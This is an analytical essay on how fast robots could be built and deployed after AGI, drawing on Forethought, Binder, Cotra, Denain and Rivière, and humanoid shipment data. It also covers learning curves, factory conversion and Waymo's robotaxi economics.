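Forethought expects many kinds of machine, spread over many factories, to make parts for one another until together they can produce everything they need, so no single robot would have to build a copy of itself.

Economists agree more about the effects of passing this threshold than about when that will happen. In a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. Today a firm has little reason to build a factory it can't staff, but with full automation it could also build the robots to run the factory.

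Automated factories would add little to total growth at first. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains, they raise the whole physical economy's growth rate as their share of it increases. If robot-run industry makes up 1% of physical output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2% a year, the total grows by 3%. Four years later, robot-run industry makes up 13% of output, and the total is growing by almost 15% a year.

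Outside investment can bring that moment forward. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays on LessWrong, models a robot-run sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives money from the rest of the economy:

yearly increase in the sector's capital = growth rate × existing capital + outside investment

If the sector doubles every year and outsiders add one unit of capital at the end of each year, it has 1, 3, 7 and 15 units at the end of the first four years. If they add two units, it has 2, 6, 14 and 30. Doubling the outside investment gains about a year, but the sector grows at the same rate in either case.

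### Why the core needs fewer occupations

A self-reproducing industrial core could arrive long before robots can do every job, because machines need little of what people buy. As Binder's breakdown of tasks showed, the core is mostly heavy industry, and many of its machines would be excavators, cranes and fixed arms rather than humanoids.

Removing the workers also removes work that exists only to support them. A mining company buys lunches and trucks with cabs, builds offices and runs payroll. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that a mine without employees needs none of these, so nobody has to automate the canteen or payroll.

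Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods could double its output in about a year, or well under two years including construction time. Robots and chips would make up so little of its output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely slow growth. If half the output went to people instead of being reinvested, the economy would still double every 20 months. People could then have rapidly growing quantities of goods while still doing all the nursing and teaching themselves.

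Such a core may be hard to separate from the rest of the economy. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, raised this problem for computer chips, which depend on ores, transport and thousands of components that few companies have much reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of that work, just as a single language model can now write code, hold a conversation and answer history questions. If they can't, the core would need many more specialized machines, and its list of occupations would be longer than Binder suggests.

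The rest of the economy would probably follow, but perhaps slowly. In the economic model of *Growth Automation and the Log Run Share* (2021), once other machines are cheap enough and it pays to use robots to make robots, robots must become cheaper relative to human wages. Every occupation that machines can do then eventually faces automation. But where people are productive enough compared with robots, they may still work in some of these occupations at any date, however distant. An economy could therefore pass the third threshold and still employ people for generations.

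### If people still do one task in twenty

Some tasks in the core may also resist automation. Binder's figure of twentyfold growth assumes that people still do one task in 20. For example, if machines take over 95% of the work in an industry with 100 workers, five people can produce what 100 used to. If the other 95 switch to the remaining tasks, the industry can run 20 times as much machinery with the same staff.

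The calculation works only if all 95 can take the remaining jobs. If just some of them can, the limit is lower:

possible growth = (5 + 95 × share who can switch) ÷ 5

| Share of displaced workers who can switch | Growth before workers run short | Time to get there if output doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20-fold | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 10.5-fold | 3.4 years |
| 10% | 2.9-fold | 1.5 years |

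Lee's point that the remaining tasks are scattered suggests that the share is low. Besides the mine in Chile, he mentions logging, replacing fiber-optic cables on telephone poles and connecting fibers in crawl spaces.

Small sites make the problem worse. At a mine with five workers, one task in 20 adds up to a quarter of a job. If the mine has to keep one full-time worker on site to do that work, output per worker rises fivefold instead of twentyfold.

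Companies could get around part of this by building new factories near available workers, paying people to move, and using AI to talk them through unfamiliar jobs. But mining and repairs have to be done where the ore deposits and telephone poles are, so a limit well below twentyfold seems more likely for them than for manufacturing.

Binder also expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by the time production has grown twentyfold. If production doubles every year, they would have more than four years to do so, but only a year and a half if just one in ten displaced workers can switch. So even if Lee's objection holds, a boom could still happen, though it could stall early. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job, hire a person for the rest and expand the whole operation, which is close to what Binder describes.

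The economists Jones and Tonetti are much more pessimistic about leftover tasks. In their model, output depends on every task, so the tasks people still do limit output even when machines do most of the work. Automation raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, compared with a world where growth doesn't accelerate. But the results are preliminary, and the pace of automation comes from ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti call the weak link in their work. A slow pace of automation would itself produce slow growth, so these figures are a poor guide to an economy where AGI has already automated 19 tasks in 20.

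### Cotra's six milestones

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) measures dependence on people by how much output would fall without them. It applies this measure to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, the factories and equipment that make them, and the power plants that run them. Each can reach three milestones, called adequacy, parity and supremacy.

| Milestone | What would happen without people | AI research | AI production |
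|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output would fall steeply, but not to zero | Within about two years of April 2026, if not already | Before production parity |
| Parity | Output would fall less than if the AI were removed | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Output would rise | Within about a year of research parity | After production parity |

Even adequacy is a demanding standard, and farming hasn't met it despite relying heavily on machines. Cotra estimates that yields would fall by well over 90% without machinery, but without people they would fall by 100%, because tractors don't plant and harvest crops on their own. At the other extreme, Cotra compares supremacy to chess, where a human partner only wastes a computer's resources.

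The two parity dates are Cotra's medians as given in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research. The post's own estimates are early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a broader version of production parity that includes the ability to win wars. The two and a half years between Cotra's dates start from parity in AI research rather than AGI, so they don't measure the robotics lag. Subtracting medians can also mislead here. For another pair of milestones, Redwood's medians were 3.5 years apart, but the expected wait was only about 1.75 years.

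Cotra's dates may already be too late. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, November 2026) discusses an investigation by METR, the AI evaluation organization where Cotra works. METR found that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra thinks the result points to much shorter timelines. Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027 a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI, a milestone similar to research parity. Faster research could also bring production parity forward, but the last stretch is harder to speed up. Planned Obsolescence describes it as mainly installing AI in enough places and manufacturing enough machines for it to control.

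Cotra's "parity" concerns how much output depends on AI compared with people, whereas cost parity concerns the price of labor. If chip production would fall by 80% without AI and by 70% without people, it has reached Cotra's parity, even if every robot in the factory costs more to run than a technician does to employ. Conversely, if robots move boxes more cheaply than people do, that job has reached cost parity, even if the sector's output would barely fall without them. Readers need to know which meaning applies before they can place a forecast of "parity in 2032" on a timeline.

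### An economy that runs without people

The fourth threshold is what Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI population, which could keep copying itself if all humans died. According to Planned Obsolescence, this would require robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, the population would also need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make new chips from them. Over longer periods it would have to find new materials, cope with pollution from its own industry and protect itself from geomagnetic storms.

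Adequacy in AI production is not quite enough for self-sufficiency. If output fell by 95% without people, some chips would still be made, but perhaps fewer than were wearing out, so the AI population would survive for a while and then shrink. Self-sufficiency requires the remaining output to replace chips faster than they wear out, just as robots need a reproduction number above 1.

The robots must also be in place in time. If people still do the repairs at power stations, the grid could fail first. Cotra doubts that AI companies and their suppliers would leave such work to people for more than a couple of years, because automating it would save them time and money. Lee's sidewalk robots are a reason to question this view, since they worked well for years without becoming common.

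Lee also thinks that much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. He suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine running. Cotra replies that companies would have a strong incentive to train AI on that knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. This reply is stronger for skills that many factories need than for the quirks of a single machine, where each mistake could ruin a batch of chips.

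Cotra would like someone to map AI production and count the people it depends on, and guesses that the count today would be tens of millions. Lee doubts that it could fall to a few thousand, even with millions of robots at work, because the remaining jobs are so scattered. Growth might be rapid for years even if people still had to do one task in 20, but AI production can't be self-sufficient while even one essential task requires people.

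### AI-directed human labor

AI could also change physical production by directing people before capable robots exist. Forethought imagines workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI watches, advises them and coordinates large projects. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
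| Better-run firms | About 3× | The top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2× | People move to manual jobs when AI takes over office work |

The factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to 10 in what it calls a rough research note. The third factor is plausible as a count of people. If a third to a half of US jobs are physical, moving everyone else into physical work would double or triple the manual workforce. But twice as many bricklayers would need twice as many bricks, and brickworks and power supplies take time to expand.

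The first two factors may overlap, because the best firms probably hire better workers. Those firms may also own better equipment, which advice alone can't provide. If each of the three factors were only 1.5, output would rise 3.4-fold. That is a third of Forethought's figure, but still far more than any economy achieves in a few years.

People might refuse to work under an AI that tells them exactly what to do. Lee hopes everyone would, but agrees that this kind of work could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Forethought also expects the pace to depend on regulation and on how well people adapt.

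Even a modest gain from AI directing human workers would make robot counts a poor guide to economic change. If AI direction doubled the output of the 53 to 80 million people in physical jobs in the US, it would add as much work as 35 to 53 million robots. It would also halve the number of workers each robot equals, if the robots hadn't improved, so ten million robots would equal 7.5 million workers instead of 15 million.

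A rise in growth after AGI would not show that robots had reached deployment scale, because the growth might come from human workers, such as electricians, following AI instructions through earpieces. In that case, a forecaster who waited for 100 million robots would date the economic effects of AGI years too late.

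## How fast robots could be built in those numbers

Robot makers are on course to ship a little over 50,000 humanoids in 2026, roughly 1% of the 4 to 5 million it would take to do a tenth of the physical work in the US. At the growth rates forecasters consider plausible, production would reach 10 million a year in four to twenty years. AGI could shorten that by creating enormous demand for robots, and later by operating robots that build more robots.

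### Current production

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of five types the world built in 2025, and how quickly each type's output had been doubling since 2022.

| Type | Built in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

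The total is almost 50 million, so a forecast of "ten million robots a year" is unclear unless the forecaster says which robots count. No one expects robot vacuum cleaners to do work like bricklaying, even with much better software. Arms are harder to classify, because they already do factory work and could do far more of it with better control. If arms count, current output is about 620,000 a year instead of 50,000, and reaching 10 million a year takes four doublings instead of nearly eight. But at the recent growth rate for arms, those four doublings would take more than 30 years, so the higher starting output helps little unless AGI greatly increases demand for arms.

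Humanoid output has kept growing quickly. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and projected over 50,000 for the whole year. It later counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, as reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000. Third-quarter shipments were about 45% above the average of the previous two quarters, which implies a doubling time of around eight months.

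Other firms get different totals. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one count of 19,100 for the whole world and another of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. For 2025, estimates range from about 13,000 (Omdia, cited in Fortune, 2026) to about 18,000 (the research firm IDC, cited in CGTN's *IDC report*, 2026). The disagreement matters less if output doubles every year, because output would then grow from the lowest of the 2026 counts to the highest in about eight months.

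Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research or collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi says most industrial deployments are still experimental, according to INFOX.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Yet Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* had forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car making would take 72% of installations in 2027. The number of robots is growing about as fast as forecasters hoped, but robots are moving into ordinary work more slowly than they hoped.

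### Doublings, stock and wear

The number of doublings between current output and a target is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio:

10 million ÷ 50,000 = 200, which is 7.6 doublings

1 billion ÷ 50,000 = 20,000, which is 14.3 doublings

| Doubling time | Years to 1 million a year | Years to 10 million a year | Years to 1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| 12 months | 4.3 | 7.6 | 14.3 |
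| 24 months | 8.6 | 15.3 | 28.6 |

Humanoid production has recently grown at close to the rate in the top row, but Denain and Rivière distrust that trend. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and demand for robots in stage shows will not reach millions. At the slow end, Todd notes that many large companies have sustained growth of around 30% a year. At that rate, output would double every 2.6 years and reach 10 million robots a year in about 20 years.

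The number of working robots reaches any given level later than a production figure might suggest. If robots last five years and output doubles every year, 100 million robots are in use about 2.4 years after production passes 10 million a year. If output doubles every two years, this takes about 3.7 years.

Once production stops growing, the rate at which robots wear out limits how many can be in use, as it does for industrial arms. Factories that built 10 million robots a year, each lasting five years, could keep at most 50 million in use. Keeping 100 million at work takes 20 million new robots a year if each lasts five years, or 33 million if each lasts three, as Todd assumes.

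### Market forecasts and what happened in 2026

Bank of America forecast 90,000 humanoids for 2026 and 1.2 million for 2030. The 2026 figure looks much too high. To reach it, manufacturers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third.

Morgan Stanley's forecast, by contrast, seems to have been too low. Fortune reported in June that the bank expected Chinese sales of around 28,000 humanoid robots for the year, but IDC attributed more than 19,000 shipments to China in the first half alone, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

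The forecast for 2030 could still be right even if the one for 2026 is wrong. Starting from 90,000, output would have to double every 13 months to reach 1.2 million. Starting from 50,000, it would have to double every 10 or 11 months, which is still slower than recent growth. Other forecasters expect less. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) put 2030 shipments at over 510,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that IDC had raised its forecast to over 750,000 by the end of September. TechNode (2026) reports a projection of 500,000.

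| Forecast | Humanoids in 2030 | Doubling time needed from 50,000 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 1.2 million | 10–11 months |
| IDC, September | Over 750,000 | 12 months |
| IDC, April | Over 510,000 | 14 months |
| TechNode | 500,000 | 14 months |

All of these are forecasts of what customers will buy as robots gradually improve, so they are a poor guide to what factories could build if AGI made robots useful very quickly.

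### After a sudden surge in demand

Denain and Rivière tried to estimate how fast robots could be built in those numbers by looking at how quickly production of other complicated goods had grown in emergencies. They assumed nearly unlimited demand and no shortage of money.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× |
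| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1× | 4.65× |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1× | 1.7× |

In the cases judged most comparable, the emergency multiplied the yearly growth factor of output by 1.4 to 2.2. Output of quadruped robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year. The same boost would raise that to 3.2- to 5-fold, doubling output every 5 to 8 months. Output of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

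These estimates, which are based on wartime production, may be too high because a wartime government can order a car company to build tanks, a power that robot buyers don't have. But the market for a machine that replaces manual workers would be far bigger than the market for artillery shells, so the estimates may instead be too low.

In their main scenario, the surge begins at the end of 2027, when they expect factories to be building 200,000 humanoids a year. Shipments so far fit that assumption well. In the third quarter of 2026, they ran at an annual rate of 64,000. If that rate doubles every nine months, the pace assumed in the scenario by then, it would reach about 230,000 at the end of 2027. Three years of emergency growth from 200,000 a year would raise production to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

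Denain and Rivière then checked whether manufacturers could build that many robots, starting with how long the factories would take. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing Western car plant takes 6 to 10 months.

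One estimate of the factory space needed to make 10 million humanoids a year is based on RoboFab, the 70,000-square-foot plant where Agility makes Digit. Agility's target is 10,000 robots a year. If the plant reaches 60% of that, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 for cars. Ten million humanoids a year would then require around 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those plants would take roughly 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

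That is few workers for such a large industry, but the estimate assumes RoboFab reaches a target 12 to 40 times its current output of 150 to 500 robots a year. Some of the gap must come from weak demand, since Agility has few orders to fill. Nobody has yet shown how densely a factory making humanoids can operate when it is busy.

Parts are a tighter limit than buildings. The scarcest are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a small motor's fast, weak spin into enough force to move a limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. The basic humanoid in the study uses six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so the supply of either type limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers got all of them.

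More elaborate hands could make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has around 50 actuators in each hand, and if most manufacturers did the same, each robot might need three times as many reducers. But a warehouse robot may need only a simple gripper.

Reducer factories can expand because the parts need tolerances of micrometers rather than nanometers, and no clean room. Denain and Rivière think current expansion plans would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030 even without a surge. That is more than any of the market forecasts above, so those forecasters must expect demand to limit sales before reducer supply does. After a surge, reducer output might grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids.

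Building 10 million humanoids a year would take more than extra reducers, because other parts would also run short. Existing output of torque sensors would cover 1.25 million humanoids a year, and that of servo motors about 4.5 million. These figures are probably too low, since manufacturers publish little about their output, but several supply chains would still have to grow at the same time. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful.

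Setting up new factories and parts suppliers would take much of 2028, leaving about two years of full-speed growth. Denain and Rivière therefore settle on lower figures than the wartime comparison gave.

| Yearly rate at the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Would need a lot to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
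| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The table gives production rates, not the number of robots in use. If humanoid output stayed at 200,000 a year through 2028 and then grew at a steady rate to between 5 and 10 million a year by the end of 2030, about 3 to 5 million humanoids would be in use by then. Even in the plausible range, it would take about three years from the start of the surge in production to have enough robots for a tenth of US physical work.

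### Converting the car industry

Todd arrives at a number a hundred times larger by asking what the world's car factories could make instead. They turn out about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, and a humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. Todd assumes that factories would be half as efficient at making robots, kilogram for kilogram:

90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg = about 840 million robots a year

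Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks converted car factories might reach that number in under five years, as car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War. Todd expects it to take much longer without them. When Todd wrote, production was around 10,000 a year, and at one doubling a year it would take 17 years to reach a billion. Help from superintelligent AI might make that 2 to 10 times faster.

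Weight is a doubtful measure of how hard something is to build, and an estimate based on factory space is less than a tenth of Todd's figure. If a humanoid plant makes 0.09 robots per square foot and a car plant makes 0.1 cars, the buildings that now produce 90 million cars could produce about 80 million humanoids, but only if they all stopped making cars.

The growth rate would also have to exceed every case in the wartime table. Going from 50,000 to a billion in five years means growing more than sevenfold every year, whereas synthetic rubber, the fastest case, grew 4.65-fold a year from almost nothing.

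A reader with strong views on manufacturing told Todd that the final assembly plant is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants are surrounded by suppliers that make seats, pumps and motors, and the whole network stops when one part is missing. The reader also argued that robots are harder to make than cars because they have many joints that need fine tolerances and individual calibration. The nearest equivalents, such as surgical robots and chip-making equipment, cost around $3 million each and are largely built by hand. The reader thought scaling up would take 20 years.

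The comparison with surgical robots is less convincing now, because the average humanoid sold for just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Koetsier, although many of those were small models. The objection about suppliers is much stronger. A billion humanoids of the kind Denain and Rivière describe would need 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times what the world makes now. A 30-fold expansion, the most they consider plausible by the end of 2030, would leave output almost 70 times too small. Car plants could supply floor space, presses, motors and trained workers, but someone would have to build most of the reducer industry from scratch.

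An industry run by people therefore seems unable to reach a billion robots a year within five years. Tens of millions a year from converted plants seems more plausible.

### When robots build robots

So far, people have built the robots. *When will androids outnumber humans?* distinguishes "direct" growth, which doesn't depend on how many robots already exist, from "replicative" growth, in which existing robots help to make new ones. Suppose human-run factories build a million robots a year, and each robot working in the industry adds one more a year. Putting 100,000 robots to work there would raise output by only 10%, while 5 million would raise it to six times its original level.

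Forethought estimates how fast robots could multiply if they did all the physical work and AI did all the thinking, with machinery no better than today's. One approach compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers added about 48 cents of value for every dollar of buildings and equipment they owned. If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the total stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

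The other approach asks how long a humanoid would take to earn its own price:

- A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
- A robot that works day and night does three times as much, and expert control by AI doubles that again, for $240,000 of work a year.
- A robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought lengthens this estimate to between one and two years, because the $100,000 covers the use of existing factories, and doubling the number of robots every few months would require building new factories in weeks. It then shortens the estimate to about a year, arguing that AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

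Both approaches give an estimate of about a year, but only after large adjustments that Forethought calls tentative. Its appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years". Forethought also notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled about every two years when demand was strong, and that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. This evidence seems to support a range of one to three years better than exactly one year.

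Outside investment could make early growth faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that growth would then be limited at first by how fast robots could be built, rather than by how fast they could pay for themselves.

Growth could also speed up as manufacturers learn. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, based on the history of other industries. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, 14.3 doublings would take about 6 years, compared with about 14 at a constant growth rate. If the growth rate doubled only after every five, they would take between 8 and 9 years.

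Forethought suggests that the number of robots might one day double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Unlike fruit flies, though, robots need power stations and reducer factories, and Forethought concedes that a single type of equipment that is hard to scale up could slow the growth of everything else.

Binder's one-year doubling accounts for such dependence between industries, but it describes an economy already devoted to building machines. To estimate how long the changeover to such an economy would take, Binder modeled it starting from the 2017 US economy, divided into 71 sectors. Each year the model splits every sector's output between consumption and new capacity, depending on how much people will give up now for faster growth later.

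The changeover takes several years because today's economy is good at making consumer goods but has too few of the machine tools that make other machines. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

Going from 50,000 robots to 20 million in four years, for example, means doubling every five or six months, which is much faster than once a year. A small industry can grow this fast by taking steel, machinery and workers from the rest of the economy, but it has to slow down once it makes up a large part of that economy. The yearly doubling therefore doesn't limit how fast the first few million robots can be built.

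The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The criticism is fair for the changeover. The model allocates the available resources well, and real investors may not. It also groups production into broad sectors, so a shortage of one type of gearbox doesn't show up in the total for machinery.

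### Why the estimates differ

| | What starts the clock | Who does the building | What limits growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | Surge in demand at the end of 2027 | People | Factory construction and reducers |
| Todd | Robots that can do many physical jobs | People in converted car plants, perhaps with AI's help | Weight of material the plants can handle |
| Forethought | Full automation of physical work | Robots directed by AI | How fast machines can make machines |
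| Binder | AGI | People at first, then robots directed by AI | Capacity of each sector |

Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots because the effect would matter only once a large number were at work. That looks reasonable for the years up to 2030. At the top of their plausible range, about 5 million humanoids would exist at the end of 2030, and factories would be building 10 million a year. If a tenth of those humanoids worked in the robot industry and each added one robot a year, output would rise by 5%. If all of them did, it would rise by 50%, but most buyers will want their robots for something else.

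Their assumption that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion matters sooner. If AGI has already arrived, it can design a reducer that is easier to make, find idle machine shops and train new workers through their earpieces in the first month, before there are any extra robots. This help could shorten the two years or more that a Western factory takes, and perhaps ease the reducer shortage, but new machine tools would still take time to build and install. The estimate of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year after three years is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a surge that AGI itself sets off. In later years, leaving out the robots' own work would make the estimate less accurate with every doubling.

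## How the three delays overlap and change order

In the invented timeline, capability arrives 2 years after AGI, cost parity after 4 and deployment scale after 11. The total lag is 11 years, not the sum of 17, because all three lags start at AGI. The stretches between the dates (2, 2 and 7 years) do add up to 11, but a forecaster who estimates each stretch separately can still get the total wrong, because companies can work on all three problems at once. They can make joints cheaper and build factories while their robots still drop cups.

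Suppose good control software takes 3 years, getting costs below US wages takes 2, and building enough factories and robots takes 5. If each effort starts only when the previous one ends, the deployment lag is 10 years. If all three start when AGI arrives, the lag is 5 years, because building the factories and robots takes longest. If manufacturers start expanding 2 years before AGI and the other two efforts start when it arrives, the lag is 3 years.

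The order can change too, within limits. For any one task, cost parity can't come before capability, because a robot must be able to do the task before it can do it as cheaply as a person. But robots could be doing a tenth of all physical work before cost parity if employers bought them for another reason, such as a shortage of workers. And if the deployment threshold is just a number of robots, it could be passed before the robots can do anything useful.

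### The learning curve

Products usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. On a learning curve, the cost per unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever built doubles. Todd assumes a 20% fall per doubling for humanoids, the same rate as for solar power. Estimates for other industries run from 5% to 40%.

cost per robot = starting cost × 0.8^(number of doublings)

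At that rate, a fall from $200,000, roughly the price of a Digit 5, to $50,000 takes 6.2 doublings of cumulative production, or 74 times as many robots. If the industry had built 1,000 robots when the cost was $200,000, it would need to build another 73,000. That would take about six years if cumulative production doubled every year and about three if it doubled every six months.

The cost-parity date can therefore depend on robots sold before parity, and someone has to cover their extra cost. If customers in this example would pay no more than $50,000 per robot, those 73,000 robots would cost $5.2 billion to build and sell for $3.7 billion, a loss of $1.5 billion. The loss would be very different at other learning rates.

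| Cost fall per doubling | Doublings to reach $50,000 | Growth in cumulative production | Loss on the way, starting from 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.7 | 7-fold | $0.2 billion |
| 20% | 6.2 | 74-fold | $1.5 billion |
| 10% | 13.2 | About 9,000-fold | About $80 billion |
| 5% | 27 | Over 100 million-fold | Out of reach |

Nobody yet knows how quickly the cost of humanoids will fall as production grows. Agility's targets for its materials cost imply a 24% fall per doubling of yearly output, but so far the cost has risen from one Digit to the next.

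The loss could be smaller than the table shows, because some customers would pay more than $50,000. A warehouse with high wages and two or three shifts might save money with a $200,000 robot, and its purchases would lower the cost for the next buyer. AGI might also find a cheaper way to make a joint before anyone had built 73,000 robots. The curve describes how cost and volume moved together in the past, which may partly be because cheaper products sell better.

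In his conversation with Cotra, Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is growing. He doesn't think repair costs fall the same way, so a robot could get cheaper to build every year and still be a bad purchase.

### Robots sold before they can do the job

Some buyers don't compare a robot with a worker. Most humanoids are now sold for entertainment, research or collecting training data, and those sales give manufacturers practice and income before their robots can do much. But a humanoid that dances on stage needs good legs more than durable hands, so its maker may learn little about the parts that wear out in a warehouse.

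Manufacturers have made four-legged robots cheap by selling them to buyers with limited needs, mostly for inspection, security and surveillance. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese manufacturers now charge over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics, with basic models at about $1,600. These robots are useful for carrying a camera around a site, but they are far from able to do most manual jobs.

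Narrow robots, such as robot vacuum cleaners, can be cheap decades before general ones. They help the general robots that come later by creating a supply of motors, batteries and sensors, but they also take the easiest work. Lee says that for most tasks a company can already buy a simpler, sturdier robot that does 90% of the job, and have a person set a box of parts next to it. If that person costs $30.50 an hour and spends a tenth of their time at each robot, a humanoid that took over the carrying would save about $3 an hour per robot, so it would have to serve several robots to pay for itself. Narrow robots could therefore delay cost parity for humanoids while bringing forward the date when robots of all kinds do a tenth of physical work.

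Teleoperation allows companies to deploy robots before any AI can run them. A Digit 5 costs about $13 an hour on Agility's assumptions. A remote operator in a low-wage country adds $6, bringing the total to $19 an hour, compared with $30.50 for an American worker. To save money, the robot would have to work at 62% of a person's speed or better, and teleoperation is usually slow. At half speed, the robot and operator cost $38 for the work a person does in an hour.

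That warehouse has reached neither the capability date nor the cost-parity date, because a person still controls the robot. But every shift the robot works produces training data. Ten thousand teleoperated robots working 40 hours a week would record about 21 million hours a year, slightly more than Figure currently collects from people. The recordings would also include the commands sent to the robot's motors, which videos of people lack. Deployment could then make the capability date earlier, although a million hours of moving identical totes would teach a robot little about other tasks.

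### Robotaxis on the three definitions

Driverless taxis have gone further through these stages than any general-purpose robot. The largest US operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, according to Sacra's investor analysis *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*. That is a reasonable capability date for carrying passengers around a mapped part of one city without a driver.

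The capability date hasn't arrived for driving anywhere a person can drive. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Remote staff also still assisted stopped cars about 4 times per 100 rides in the third quarter, according to Hubbard's figures from California's regulator.

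Remote assistance costs Waymo little per car. The company had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. At $30.50 an hour, one assistant for every 43 cars adds about 70 cents per car per hour. Chinese regulators long required roughly one for every three cars, which would add about $10 at the same wage. A safety rule can therefore delay cost parity even if the technology stays the same.

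The cost-parity date is much harder to establish, because Waymo doesn't publish its cost per mile. Its fares in summer 2025 were 31% higher than Uber's and 41% higher than Lyft's, according to a price comparison cited by The Daily Upside (2025). But fares reflect what riders will pay, and a company can charge more than its rivals and still lose money.

The blog Live in the Future roughly estimates that Waymo's newest vehicle costs about $46,000 a year in depreciation, insurance, charging, maintenance, remote help and cleaning. At the 120 miles a day the blog assumes, that is $1.04 a mile. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles had no rider aboard, so the cost per mile with a passenger would be about $2.

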